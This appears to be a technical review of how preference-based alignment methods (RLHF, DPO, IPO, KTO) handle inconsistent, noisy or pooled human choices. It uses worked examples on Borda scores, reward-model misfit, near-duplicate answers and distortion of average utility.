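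People's goals may still be knowable despite this result. People often agree about which of their friends' choices are mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is only because they share assumptions that don't come from observing behavior. For instance, we might assume that Marta's evening regret is sincere and reflects her goals better than her afternoon purchase does. The doctor who "purified" a patient's answers with prospect theory made a similar assumption.

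Later researchers have tried building in such assumptions. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in 2021 that irrational behavior can even help a method infer rewards if the method models the irrationality correctly, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025).

### Rewards that add up over time

Reinforcement learning systems usually act over many steps and try to maximize their total reward. According to the "reward hypothesis", every goal can be expressed as maximizing total reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proved that some goals can't be expressed this way if the reward for each step depends only on the current situation and action.

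Suppose an AI cook should serve soup on exactly one of two days. Let soup and curry earn rewards a and b on Monday, and c and d on Tuesday:

| Monday | Tuesday | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | curry | yes | a + d |
| curry | soup | yes | b + c |
| soup | soup | no | a + c |
| curry | curry | no | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable plans. Whatever the four numbers are, at least one acceptable plan therefore scores no higher than one of the unacceptable plans.

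The problem disappears if Tuesday's reward can depend on what the cook served on Monday. This solution is like counting the last apple in the bowl as a separate option, and it has the same drawback: a reward that depends on the whole past can describe anything. Another solution is to use two rewards, one that counts soups and one that counts curries, and require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can characterize any set of acceptable policies, if the policies involve no randomness.

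Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable single reward exists for a task and construct one if it does. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues then showed that the hypothesis requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms plus one more. Summed rewards therefore require completeness and independence, and common answers to the Allais paradox violate independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can't encode goals that involve options a person can't compare.

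### Direct preference optimization

After fitting rewards with the Bradley–Terry equation, RLHF trains a policy π to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × average of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π₀ is the model before this training and both averages are over the policy's own answers. The second term is the penalty for moving away from π₀. Many papers write β for the strength of this penalty, which is the inverse of optimization strength as defined here.

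Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model without changing what the method assumes. They started from a known formula for the best policy:

π(A) = π₀(A) × e^(β × reward of A) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, but it is very expensive to calculate because it involves all possible answers. Solving for the reward gives

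reward of A = (1/β) × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + (1/β) × log Z

Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so when we subtract the same expression for B, the Z terms cancel:

log-odds of A over B = (1/β) × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Every policy therefore predicts a choice rate for every pair of answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and β is 0.5. The log-odds of that choice are 1.10, so training must multiply the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(1.10/0.5), or 9. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A nine times as often as B. If the original gave B 18 times as often as A, the trained model still gives B twice as often, although people prefer A.

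The right-hand side of the last equation is a number for A minus a number for B. For any three answers A, B and C, the predicted log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must then sum to zero, so no policy can reproduce choice rates that fail this test for Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every set of Bradley–Terry rewards has a policy that represents it. DPO's equation therefore allows exactly the same choice rates as a Bradley–Terry reward model.

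Many newer methods keep the assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two of them, SimPO and GRPO, as Bradley–Terry methods. SimPO drops the comparison with the original model, and GRPO scores answers relative to others in the same group.

### What happens when everyone agrees

If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the odds of preferring A are infinite, so the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap in reward between them. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best policy then never gives answer B, however strong the penalty for moving away from the original model.

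Small samples produce the same result by chance. If people choose A 80% of the time and a developer records three choices, there is a 51% chance that all three are for A. If the developer records only one choice per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this than DPO in practice because developers discourage reward models from giving extreme scores. The reward model then fits the data less closely, which keeps the policy nearer to the original model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

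Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses choice probabilities instead of log-odds. An answer's reward is its Borda score, the probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn at random from those used for comparison. If A always beats B and the two appear equally often, A's score is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, with an answer compared to itself counted as a tie. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7 rather than making them infinite.

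IPO doesn't need transitive choices, because a Borda score exists for any set of choice rates. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO partly for this reason. But IPO still gives each answer a single number that depends on the other answers in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the best IPO policy from the choice rates, the comparison distribution and the original policy.

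Suppose again that Marta chooses curry over soup 55% of the time, curry over salad 60% of the time, and soup over salad 95% of the time. If all three dishes appear equally often, soup scores 0.63 and curry 0.55. If salad makes up a tenth of the comparison dishes and the other two share the rest equally, curry leads by 0.53 to 0.52, even though Marta's preferences haven't changed.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

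Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need comparisons at all. People mark individual answers as good or bad, which is cheaper. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the idea from prospect theory that people judge outcomes against a reference point. Let r be log(π / π₀) for an answer, and let z be the average of r over the policy's own answers. The method maximizes

value of a good answer = σ(k × (r − z))

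value of a bad answer = σ(k × (z − r))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that turns Bradley–Terry score gaps into probabilities, and k sets how quickly it flattens. An answer far from the reference point has little effect on training, so KTO largely ignores some mislabeled examples and some that are just hard to learn.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses less of prospect theory than its name suggests. It leaves out decision weights because annotators don't see the policy's probabilities, yet those weights accounted for most of prospect theory's advantage when students priced gambles. By default, it also leaves out loss aversion and weights good and bad answers equally, whereas Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains for the median person. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend settings that give good answers up to 1.5 times as much total weight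 as bad ones, the opposite of loss aversion. They acknowledge that people's value function for text is "almost certainly different" from the one for money gambles.

In one test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school math problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered KTO's score to 42.0%. This suggests the curve helps training, but the result is weak evidence about human preferences because math problems have right answers.

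Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory feedback better than DPO. They prove that DPO can leave a policy favoring the answer most people reject, as in the 18-to-1 example above, while a KTO update with equal weights makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because DPO also made the majority's answer relatively more likely in that example, reducing the odds against it from 18-to-1 to 2-to-1.

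Good-or-bad labels can't represent circular preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues turned comparisons into labels by marking each winner good and each loser bad. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer gets one good label and one bad label, so the labels don't show the circle.

### The assumptions side by side

In the table, "yes" means that the formula linking choices to scores needs the condition.

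| Method | Completeness | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Meaningful differences | One shared utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational inverse reinforcement learning | yes | yes | yes | yes | no, one per person |
| RLHF | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IPO | yes | no | no | yes | no, averages people |
| KTO | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
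| Does the human evidence support it? | doubtful | mostly | no | partly | no |

All five methods treat every choice or label as a judgment, even if the person couldn't compare the answers. KTO's reference point can move when the other answers change, but it moves by the same amount for every answer, so KTO can't reproduce the effect of a decoy that changes which of two answers people prefer.

Transitivity has the best support, since people rarely show stable circular preferences outside gambles designed to produce them. The assumption that differences in utility are meaningful has only partial support, because people can choose consistently when the options are easy to compare as well as when they strongly prefer one. Methods that use Bradley–Terry also assume a specific curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities, an assumption the table omits.

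### What annotators believe about the system

A formula can also be wrong about what people are judging. In robotics and games, annotators often compare short clips of a system's behavior, and developers assume that

log-odds of clip A over clip B = η × (total for A − total for B)

The most common version assumes that annotators judge a clip by the total reward the system collects in it. Knox and colleagues (2024) proposed that they instead judge how close each action came to the best available one, assuming the system acts perfectly afterward. Dandekar and colleagues replace that assumption with whatever the annotator believes the system can do. For example, an annotator who trusts a car to stay on the road may approve of it driving along a cliff edge to save time, while one who expects it to swerve may prefer a slower road inland.

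They first simulated annotators in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The system made a certain share of its moves at random, and the simulated annotators judged 100 recorded paths according to what they believed that share was. The table shows the average return after training:

| Actual share of random moves | Annotator assumes none | Annotator is right | Annotator assumes half |
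|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 | 3.47 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 | −0.32 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 | −4.14 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four rows. Underestimating a perfect system lowered the result by more than four points, while overestimating a half-random one lowered it by about one. A different grid could easily reverse this difference, for example by making the cliffs harder to avoid.

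Dandekar and colleagues then recruited 259 people to compare driving videos. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, 46 remained in each.

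People who had seen a crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen a good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the size of the effect on ordinary labels is uncertain. Still, reward models trained separately on the two groups' labels would have learned different rewards, even though both groups judged clips from the same set.

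### How often do annotators agree?

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues report in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that in some studies, two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers agree only about 65% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

The rate at which annotators agree with each other limits how well any reward model can predict an individual annotator's choices. If every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, 65% agreement would mean that about 77% of people preferred the more popular answer in each pair, so no model could predict more than about 77% of individual choices. But people might agree completely on 30% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, which would lower the limit to 65%. A reward model that predicts 70% of labels correctly could therefore be close to the limit.

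Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Pitis and colleagues note that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They used GPT-4 Turbo to build a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two contexts that reverse the preference. A reward model predicted 51% of the preferences without the context and 87% with it. Because of how the dataset was built, no model could average better than 50% without the context, so the experiment doesn't measure how often context reverses real annotators' preferences. It does show that a reward model can treat a consistent preference as noise if the data omit what the preference depends on.

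### Are AI judges more consistent?

Developers increasingly use language models to label answers in place of people. Dandekar and colleagues cite two studies in which AI labeled how positive a text is more consistently than people did. Comparing two chatbot answers is harder, and AI judgments can depend heavily on style.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judges compared answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. Some reversals may be reasonable, since a more confident answer to an open-ended question can be better.

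A second test avoided that problem by telling the judges to consider only whether answers followed formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed all of them. The judges gave the two answers the same score at least 85% of the time when rating them separately, but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues didn't run the same tests on people.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave 20 open models five sets of gambles, including Tversky's, in six formats. They conclude that the models violated transitivity far more often than people do. In their data, the models' majority choices failed to form a ranking in about a quarter of cases. But they counted every violation, however small, while studies of people usually count only those that chance is unlikely to explain.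 Ranyard and colleagues' Bayesian analysis favored circular majority choices for 40% of people on such gambles, so the models may be no worse than people.

Song and colleagues also gave 12 of the models a record of the last ten choices, which made them less consistent. The average number of cases in which majority choices formed a ranking fell from about 23 of 30 to 11. The study left out the leading closed models and tested choices between gambles rather than judgments of answers, so it can't show whether the best AI judges are more consistent than people.

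## What does a reward model learn when the choices do not fit it?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces scores even when no set of scores matches people's choices. Unlimited comparisons would remove estimation error but leave this representation error. The scores would still depend on how often the developer asks about each pair, as well as on people's choice rates. That frequency has nothing to do with what people want, but it can change which answer scores highest.

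### The closest available fit

Training lowers a penalty that is large when the scores gave a low probability to the choice a person made. If people choose A over B with probability p and the scores predict q, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p. Any other prediction adds an extra penalty of

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same error costs more near certainty. Predicting 50% when the true rate is 60% adds 0.020, while predicting 80% when the true rate is 90% adds 0.037.

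Pukdee and colleagues prove that training minimizes the average of this extra penalty, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If a set of scores reproduces the choice rates exactly, training finds it. Otherwise, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true rates, and pairs that people rarely compare have little influence on the result.

They checked this on artificial data, with between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. When the choice rates fit a Bradley–Terry model, more data reduced the average error in the predicted rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. They then changed the rates so that no scores could fit, while keeping the closest scores the same. Training approached those scores as before, but the average error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The two reward models end up with nearly the same scores, so a developer can't detect the misfit from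 the scores alone.

### Why the scores rank answers by win rate

Identity preference optimization uses Borda scores on purpose. An ordinary reward model ranks answers the same way, although the Bradley–Terry equation doesn't mention them.

To see why, suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison independently from one list, and let D(Z) be the share of draws that give answer Z. Each answer can have any score. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to A's score can't improve the fit, so the derivative of the penalty is zero. For a single comparison between A and Z, that derivative is the predicted probability of A over Z minus the actual one. Adding up over all of A's possible opponents gives

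sum over Z of D(Z) × [predicted P(A over Z) − actual P(A over Z)] = 0

A's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn opponent therefore equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score.

The predicted win rate of an answer with score t is

f(t) = sum over Z of D(Z) / (1 + e^−(t − score of Z))

Every term rises with t, and f is the same function for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score.

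Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the theorem for RLHF. The theorem requires finite scores, which may not exist if everyone agrees about some pair. When answers are drawn evenly, a small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the ranking. The proof also assumes that every answer is compared with the same mix of other answers. If good answers are mostly compared with other good answers, f differs from one answer to the next, and the ranking may not follow win rates.

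### The same people, a different winner

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. If the developer draws the three answers equally often, their Borda scores are:

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.50
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- C: (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.40

Each sum treats an answer compared with itself as a tie. B ranks first. Suppose instead that 10% of draws give A, 80% give B and 10% give C. A's score becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.57, while B's is 0.53 and C's is 0.19. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

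The fitted scores predict these choice rates:

| | Actual rate | Predicted, even draws | Predicted, mostly B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| B over C | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% | 14% |

With even draws, every prediction is wrong by 20 points. When most draws give B, the predictions for B's pairs improve, but the prediction for C over A is wrong by 46 points. That error has little effect on the fit because only 6% of the comparisons of different answers are between A and C.

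The winner can change even when the majority choices form a ranking. They form a circle for A, B and C, so one could argue that no ranking of those three is correct. Marta's majority choices do form a ranking, with curry first, but soup has the higher Borda score unless salad is rare.

The comparison distribution can't reverse the ranking of two answers if the one that wins their direct comparison also does at least as well against every other answer, because its Borda score is then higher whatever the mix of opponents. This condition holds whenever choice rates rise with the gap between some underlying scores, even if they don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking also matches the ranking by average utility if unrecorded influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer's utility.

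A reversal can happen only if the loser of the direct comparison beats some third answer more often than the winner does. Here, soup loses to curry but beats salad much more often than curry does.

Developers can avoid this problem by collecting several judgments of each pair and training on the majority choice alone, which Halpern and colleagues report is common. With an unrestricted reward model, the fitted ranking then matches the majority ranking whenever one exists, so curry would come first. But the method treats a 55% majority the same as a 95% one.

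### Evidence from real comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback matched 82% of the test labels. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets matched 74% and 75%. The datasets differ in topics and annotators as well as comparison distributions, and another reward model supplied the test labels. So the result shows that the choice of comparisons matters in practice. It does not show how often that choice reverses a ranking, as in the A, B and C example.

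Real data can also mix answers to different questions. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half of the labels record which response is more helpful and half which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

| Trained on | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
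|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the prompts. Its training data didn't record which question each rater had answered, so one score had to stand for both qualities. The experiment used real human labels but didn't calculate Borda scores for the responses, so it is only indirect evidence for the theorem.

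### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings. If a developer samples ten answers and eight are paraphrases of B, one is A and one is C, then drawing uniformly from the ten gives B 80% of the time. That is the distribution that puts A first in the example above. With one copy each of A and C, B ties with A when there are four copies of B and falls behind A when there are five. Extra copies of C would instead help B, because B beats C so often, so someone who wanted to promote B could add weak answers like C.

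*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit has this weakness even when the new answer is only almost identical to an old one. However similar the two are, adding the new one can change the scores by more than some fixed amount.

To limit the effect of near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose the space is a square with answers at three of its corners. The corner between the other two gets a weight of 25%, and the others get 37.5% each. If a near-copy appears beside one of the 37.5% corners, the corner and its copy share 42%, instead of counting as two full answers. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies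 have little effect on a reward model fitted this way, as long as people's preferences change smoothly across the space.

Someone still has to decide which answers are close together. Developers usually measure closeness by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model assigns to texts. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" might have similar embeddings even though people would judge them very differently.

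Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted version, each topic's average score stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that this doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. The effect is supported by a proof and a simulation, but no human annotators took part, so it hasn't been measured in real preference data.

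### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem applies to an unrestricted reward model, which can give each answer its own score. Such a model never reverses a unanimous preference, at least if each person ranks the answers consistently. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to that answer, so A has the higher Borda score.

Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Suppose two-thirds of people judge answers only by accuracy and the rest only by warmth:

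| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 3 |
| K | 2 | 2 |
| L | 4 | 1 |

People choose K over J, L over K and L over J two-thirds of the time each. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores put K 0.47 above J and L 0.47 above K. Now suppose the reward model must use the formula a × accuracy + b × warmth. The two gaps require

a − b = 0.47

2a − b = 0.47

so a is 0 and b is −0.47. The reward model ignores accuracy and penalizes warmth, although nobody dislikes either. Give it a new answer M with an accuracy of 3 and a warmth of 4. Everyone prefers M to both J and K, but the reward model ranks M last.

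Scoring answers by accuracy alone would have matched every majority's preference. Training doesn't produce that solution because it also fits the scores to the size of each majority. L's accuracy exceeds K's by twice as much as K's exceeds J's, but both majorities are two to one.

Adding comparisons with M would help here, but not in every case. If M were only 0.01 better than J on each quality, the best fit would still rank M below J, even with the same number of comparisons for each of the six pairs. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that linear reward models can fail this way under Bradley–Terry and many similar training methods.

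Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the proof to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, with limits on the size of their parameters. In their explanation, disagreement between people keeps the weights small, because a large score gap in either direction contradicts somebody's choices. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, then have the most influence on how training uses those weights, so the model can fail to reflect a unanimous preference about a small, unusual difference.

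The proofs construct a new set of answers for each size of reward model, so they don't show that a large model would fail on a particular dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear models preserve unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Even then, the models can reverse a majority preference.

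Unlike the near-duplicate problem, this failure has been observed in human data. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used rankings from a study of group deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. They fitted linear rewards to 500 questions at a time:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
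|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Their alternative | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The alternative directly penalizes putting a pair in the wrong order, regardless of the size of the majority. It used the same features and the same kind of linear formula, so the formula alone can't account for most of the Bradley–Terry reversals. Many of the reversed majorities may have been three-to-two votes, where getting the order wrong matters little. Both methods were tested on the same comparisons used to fit them, so the gap could be smaller on new statements. Developers also usually train the features along with the final formula, which makes a reward model more flexible than it was here.

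### Differences that people don't notice

A 50–50 split among raters can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way the raters miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting choice sharpness η vary from pair to pair. η is high when the difference between the answers is obvious and low when it is subtle, however important the difference is.

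Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0:

| | Difference in value | η | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

For example, C might be a polished answer with a false claim that few raters check, while B is more clearly written than C. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But if the answers are drawn equally often, B's Borda score is 0.59 and A's is 0.57, so the reward model ranks B first.

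More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because they reveal only η multiplied by the difference in value. Xing proves that many different sets of values can explain the same choice rates, so a larger reward model wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. A developer also needs information about how hard each comparison was.

There is evidence that η varies between people, though it comes from a task with right answers. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The sharpest participant's η was six times that of the least sharp. The example above needs η to vary between pairs, which could happen in a preference dataset if different people judge different pairs.

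Xing also looked for misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 15,001 votes on 32 models and gave one score to each model, not to each answer. The circular part of the log-odds, which no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2% of the total. Chance would produce about 2.5%, and a result this high would be unlikely if a single set of scores were correct (p = 0.008). After a rough correction for chance, the misfit is 0.0013 bits per comparison, which is equivalent to predicting choice rates that are off by about two percentage points.

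When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The votes also combine many people and prompts, which can produce a circular part even if every voter is fully attentive. The Arena votes are therefore evidence that a single set of scores fits imperfectly, but they don't show that limited attention is the cause or that it has ranked a worse model first.

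## What more is lost when many people's choices are pooled?

Developers train chatbots on comparisons from many people, and the pooled choices can violate conditions that each person satisfies. Suppose Marta, Ben and a third colleague, Nina, always choose according to these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | curry | soup | salad |
| Ben | soup | salad | curry |
| Nina | salad | curry | soup |

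Marta and Nina choose curry over soup, Marta and Ben choose soup over salad, and Ben and Nina choose salad over curry. The majority choices form a circle, although nobody's own preferences do. As Halpern and colleagues point out, no option in such a circle beats all the others, so any method of picking one best dish must overrule a majority. The pooled choice rates are the same as those of the advisor whose ranking changed with her teaching day, so Bradley–Terry scores fit them just as badly.

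Pooled choices can also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when they don't run in a circle. Suppose half of a group fit the model exactly, choosing A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. They then choose A over C 98.8% of the time. The other half are indifferent among all three, so they choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. The pooled rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 74% for A over C, but given the first two rates, the model requires 84.5% for the third.

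This happens because a pooled rate averages people's choice probabilities, which don't rise in a straight line with utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies the same problem in DPO. When people differ, the policy with the highest average reward depends on the average reward gap between two answers. But that average doesn't determine how often people choose one answer over the other, so DPO can't recover that policy from choice rates. The paper also proves that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone.

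### What an even split can hide

Suppose people choose answers A and B equally often. At least three populations could produce this result if everyone follows Bradley–Terry with a choice sharpness η of 5:

| Population | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives both answers 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half give A 1 and B 0, half the reverse | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% give A 1 and B 0, 80% give A 0 and B 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

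In the last population, the minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority 38%, so A is chosen about 50% of the time overall. A is two and a half times as good as B on average, but you can't tell that from the comparisons.

The first two populations have the same averages, but the choice of answer matters much more in the second, because either answer leaves half the people with nothing. Someone who cares about how utility is distributed would want to tell these populations apart. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so maximizing the product selects the first.

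Raters may also split evenly because they had to pick an answer when they wanted to pick neither. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when comparisons can distinguish these forced choices from lasting differences between people.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method achieves only half the best achievable average utility.

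Their analysis assumes that:

- each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, but everyone has the same η
- all utilities lie between 0 and 1
- the developer has unlimited comparisons, so estimation error disappears

Under these assumptions, they prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. The proof uses a population like the last one in the table, but with many more answers. Suppose there are 100, and the majority give 0.1 to every answer except A, while the minority give 0 to every answer except A. Each of the 4,950 pairs then splits evenly. The data would look the same if any other answer were the special one, so a method can only guess and will almost always miss A.

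The formula compares the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at zero with its average slope between 0 and 1. When η is 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the choice rate from 50% to 62%. A gap of 1 raises it from 50% to 99%, so a gap ten times as large produces an increase only about four times as large. Comparisons therefore give many mild preferences too much influence relative to a few strong ones. This problem would not occur if choice probabilities rose linearly with the utility gap.

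| η | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss is larger when people choose more consistently (higher η). If people always pick the answer they prefer, a slight preference and a strong one lead to the same choice. If η is low, a person's chance of picking an answer still depends on how much she prefers it, so the strength of her preference affects the pooled rate. However, developers then need more data to measure the rates accurately.

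To get a plausible value for η, Gölz and colleagues suppose that 1% of the time, a person picks their least favorite answer over their favorite. That makes η about 4.6 and the bound about 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case. Nash learning, which compares policies directly instead of scoring answers, achieves the lowest possible distortion.

### Why RLHF can do worse

If nothing limits how far the policy can drift from the starting model, RLHF puts all its probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that in this case RLHF's distortion is always above the lowest possible value, and is at least about η when η is large. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

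A limit on drift can make the loss grow exponentially with η. Here is a version of their example with η at 5:

| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

People choose A over B 71% of the time, but they choose B over C 3.6% of the time and A over C only 3.2%. If 99% of the answers drawn for comparison are C, the Borda scores depend mostly on the comparisons with C, so the reward model ranks B above A. This ranking does no harm if the policy can move to C, which scores highest. But if the starting model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C, a limit on drift from that model keeps C rare. RLHF then effectively chooses between A and B, and it picks B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. With η at 10 and the other numbers adjusted to match, A's average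 utility is more than 600 times B's.

This failure depends on a large mismatch between the comparison distribution and the starting model, so developers can avoid it by drawing the answers for comparison from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues could not determine RLHF's distortion in that case, although they know it is at least about η for large η. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reconsiders the exponential result for RLHF with limits on how extreme rewards can be, and describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner."

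Distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in a comparison don't come from independent draws. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their result means the top-ranked model could in principle be far less useful on average than another on the list, though they have no evidence that this has happened.

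### Asking each person more than once

Asking each person twice can recover some of the information that a single answer leaves out. Suppose everyone in the three evenly split populations compares A and B twice, independently each time. The two answers match 50% of the time in the indifferent population, 99% in the one with two opposed camps, and 62% in the one with the intense minority. A developer could use these rates to tell the populations apart, but only by recording which answers came from the same person.

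Two answers from each person still don't reveal whether the minority loves A or hates it. Suppose 20% of people value A at 0 and B at 1, while the other 80% value A at 0.1 and B at 0. The votes again split evenly and people again repeat their answer 62% of the time, but B is now better on average. A third answer would help, because 24% of people would pick A all three times if the minority loves it, compared with 19% if the minority hates it.

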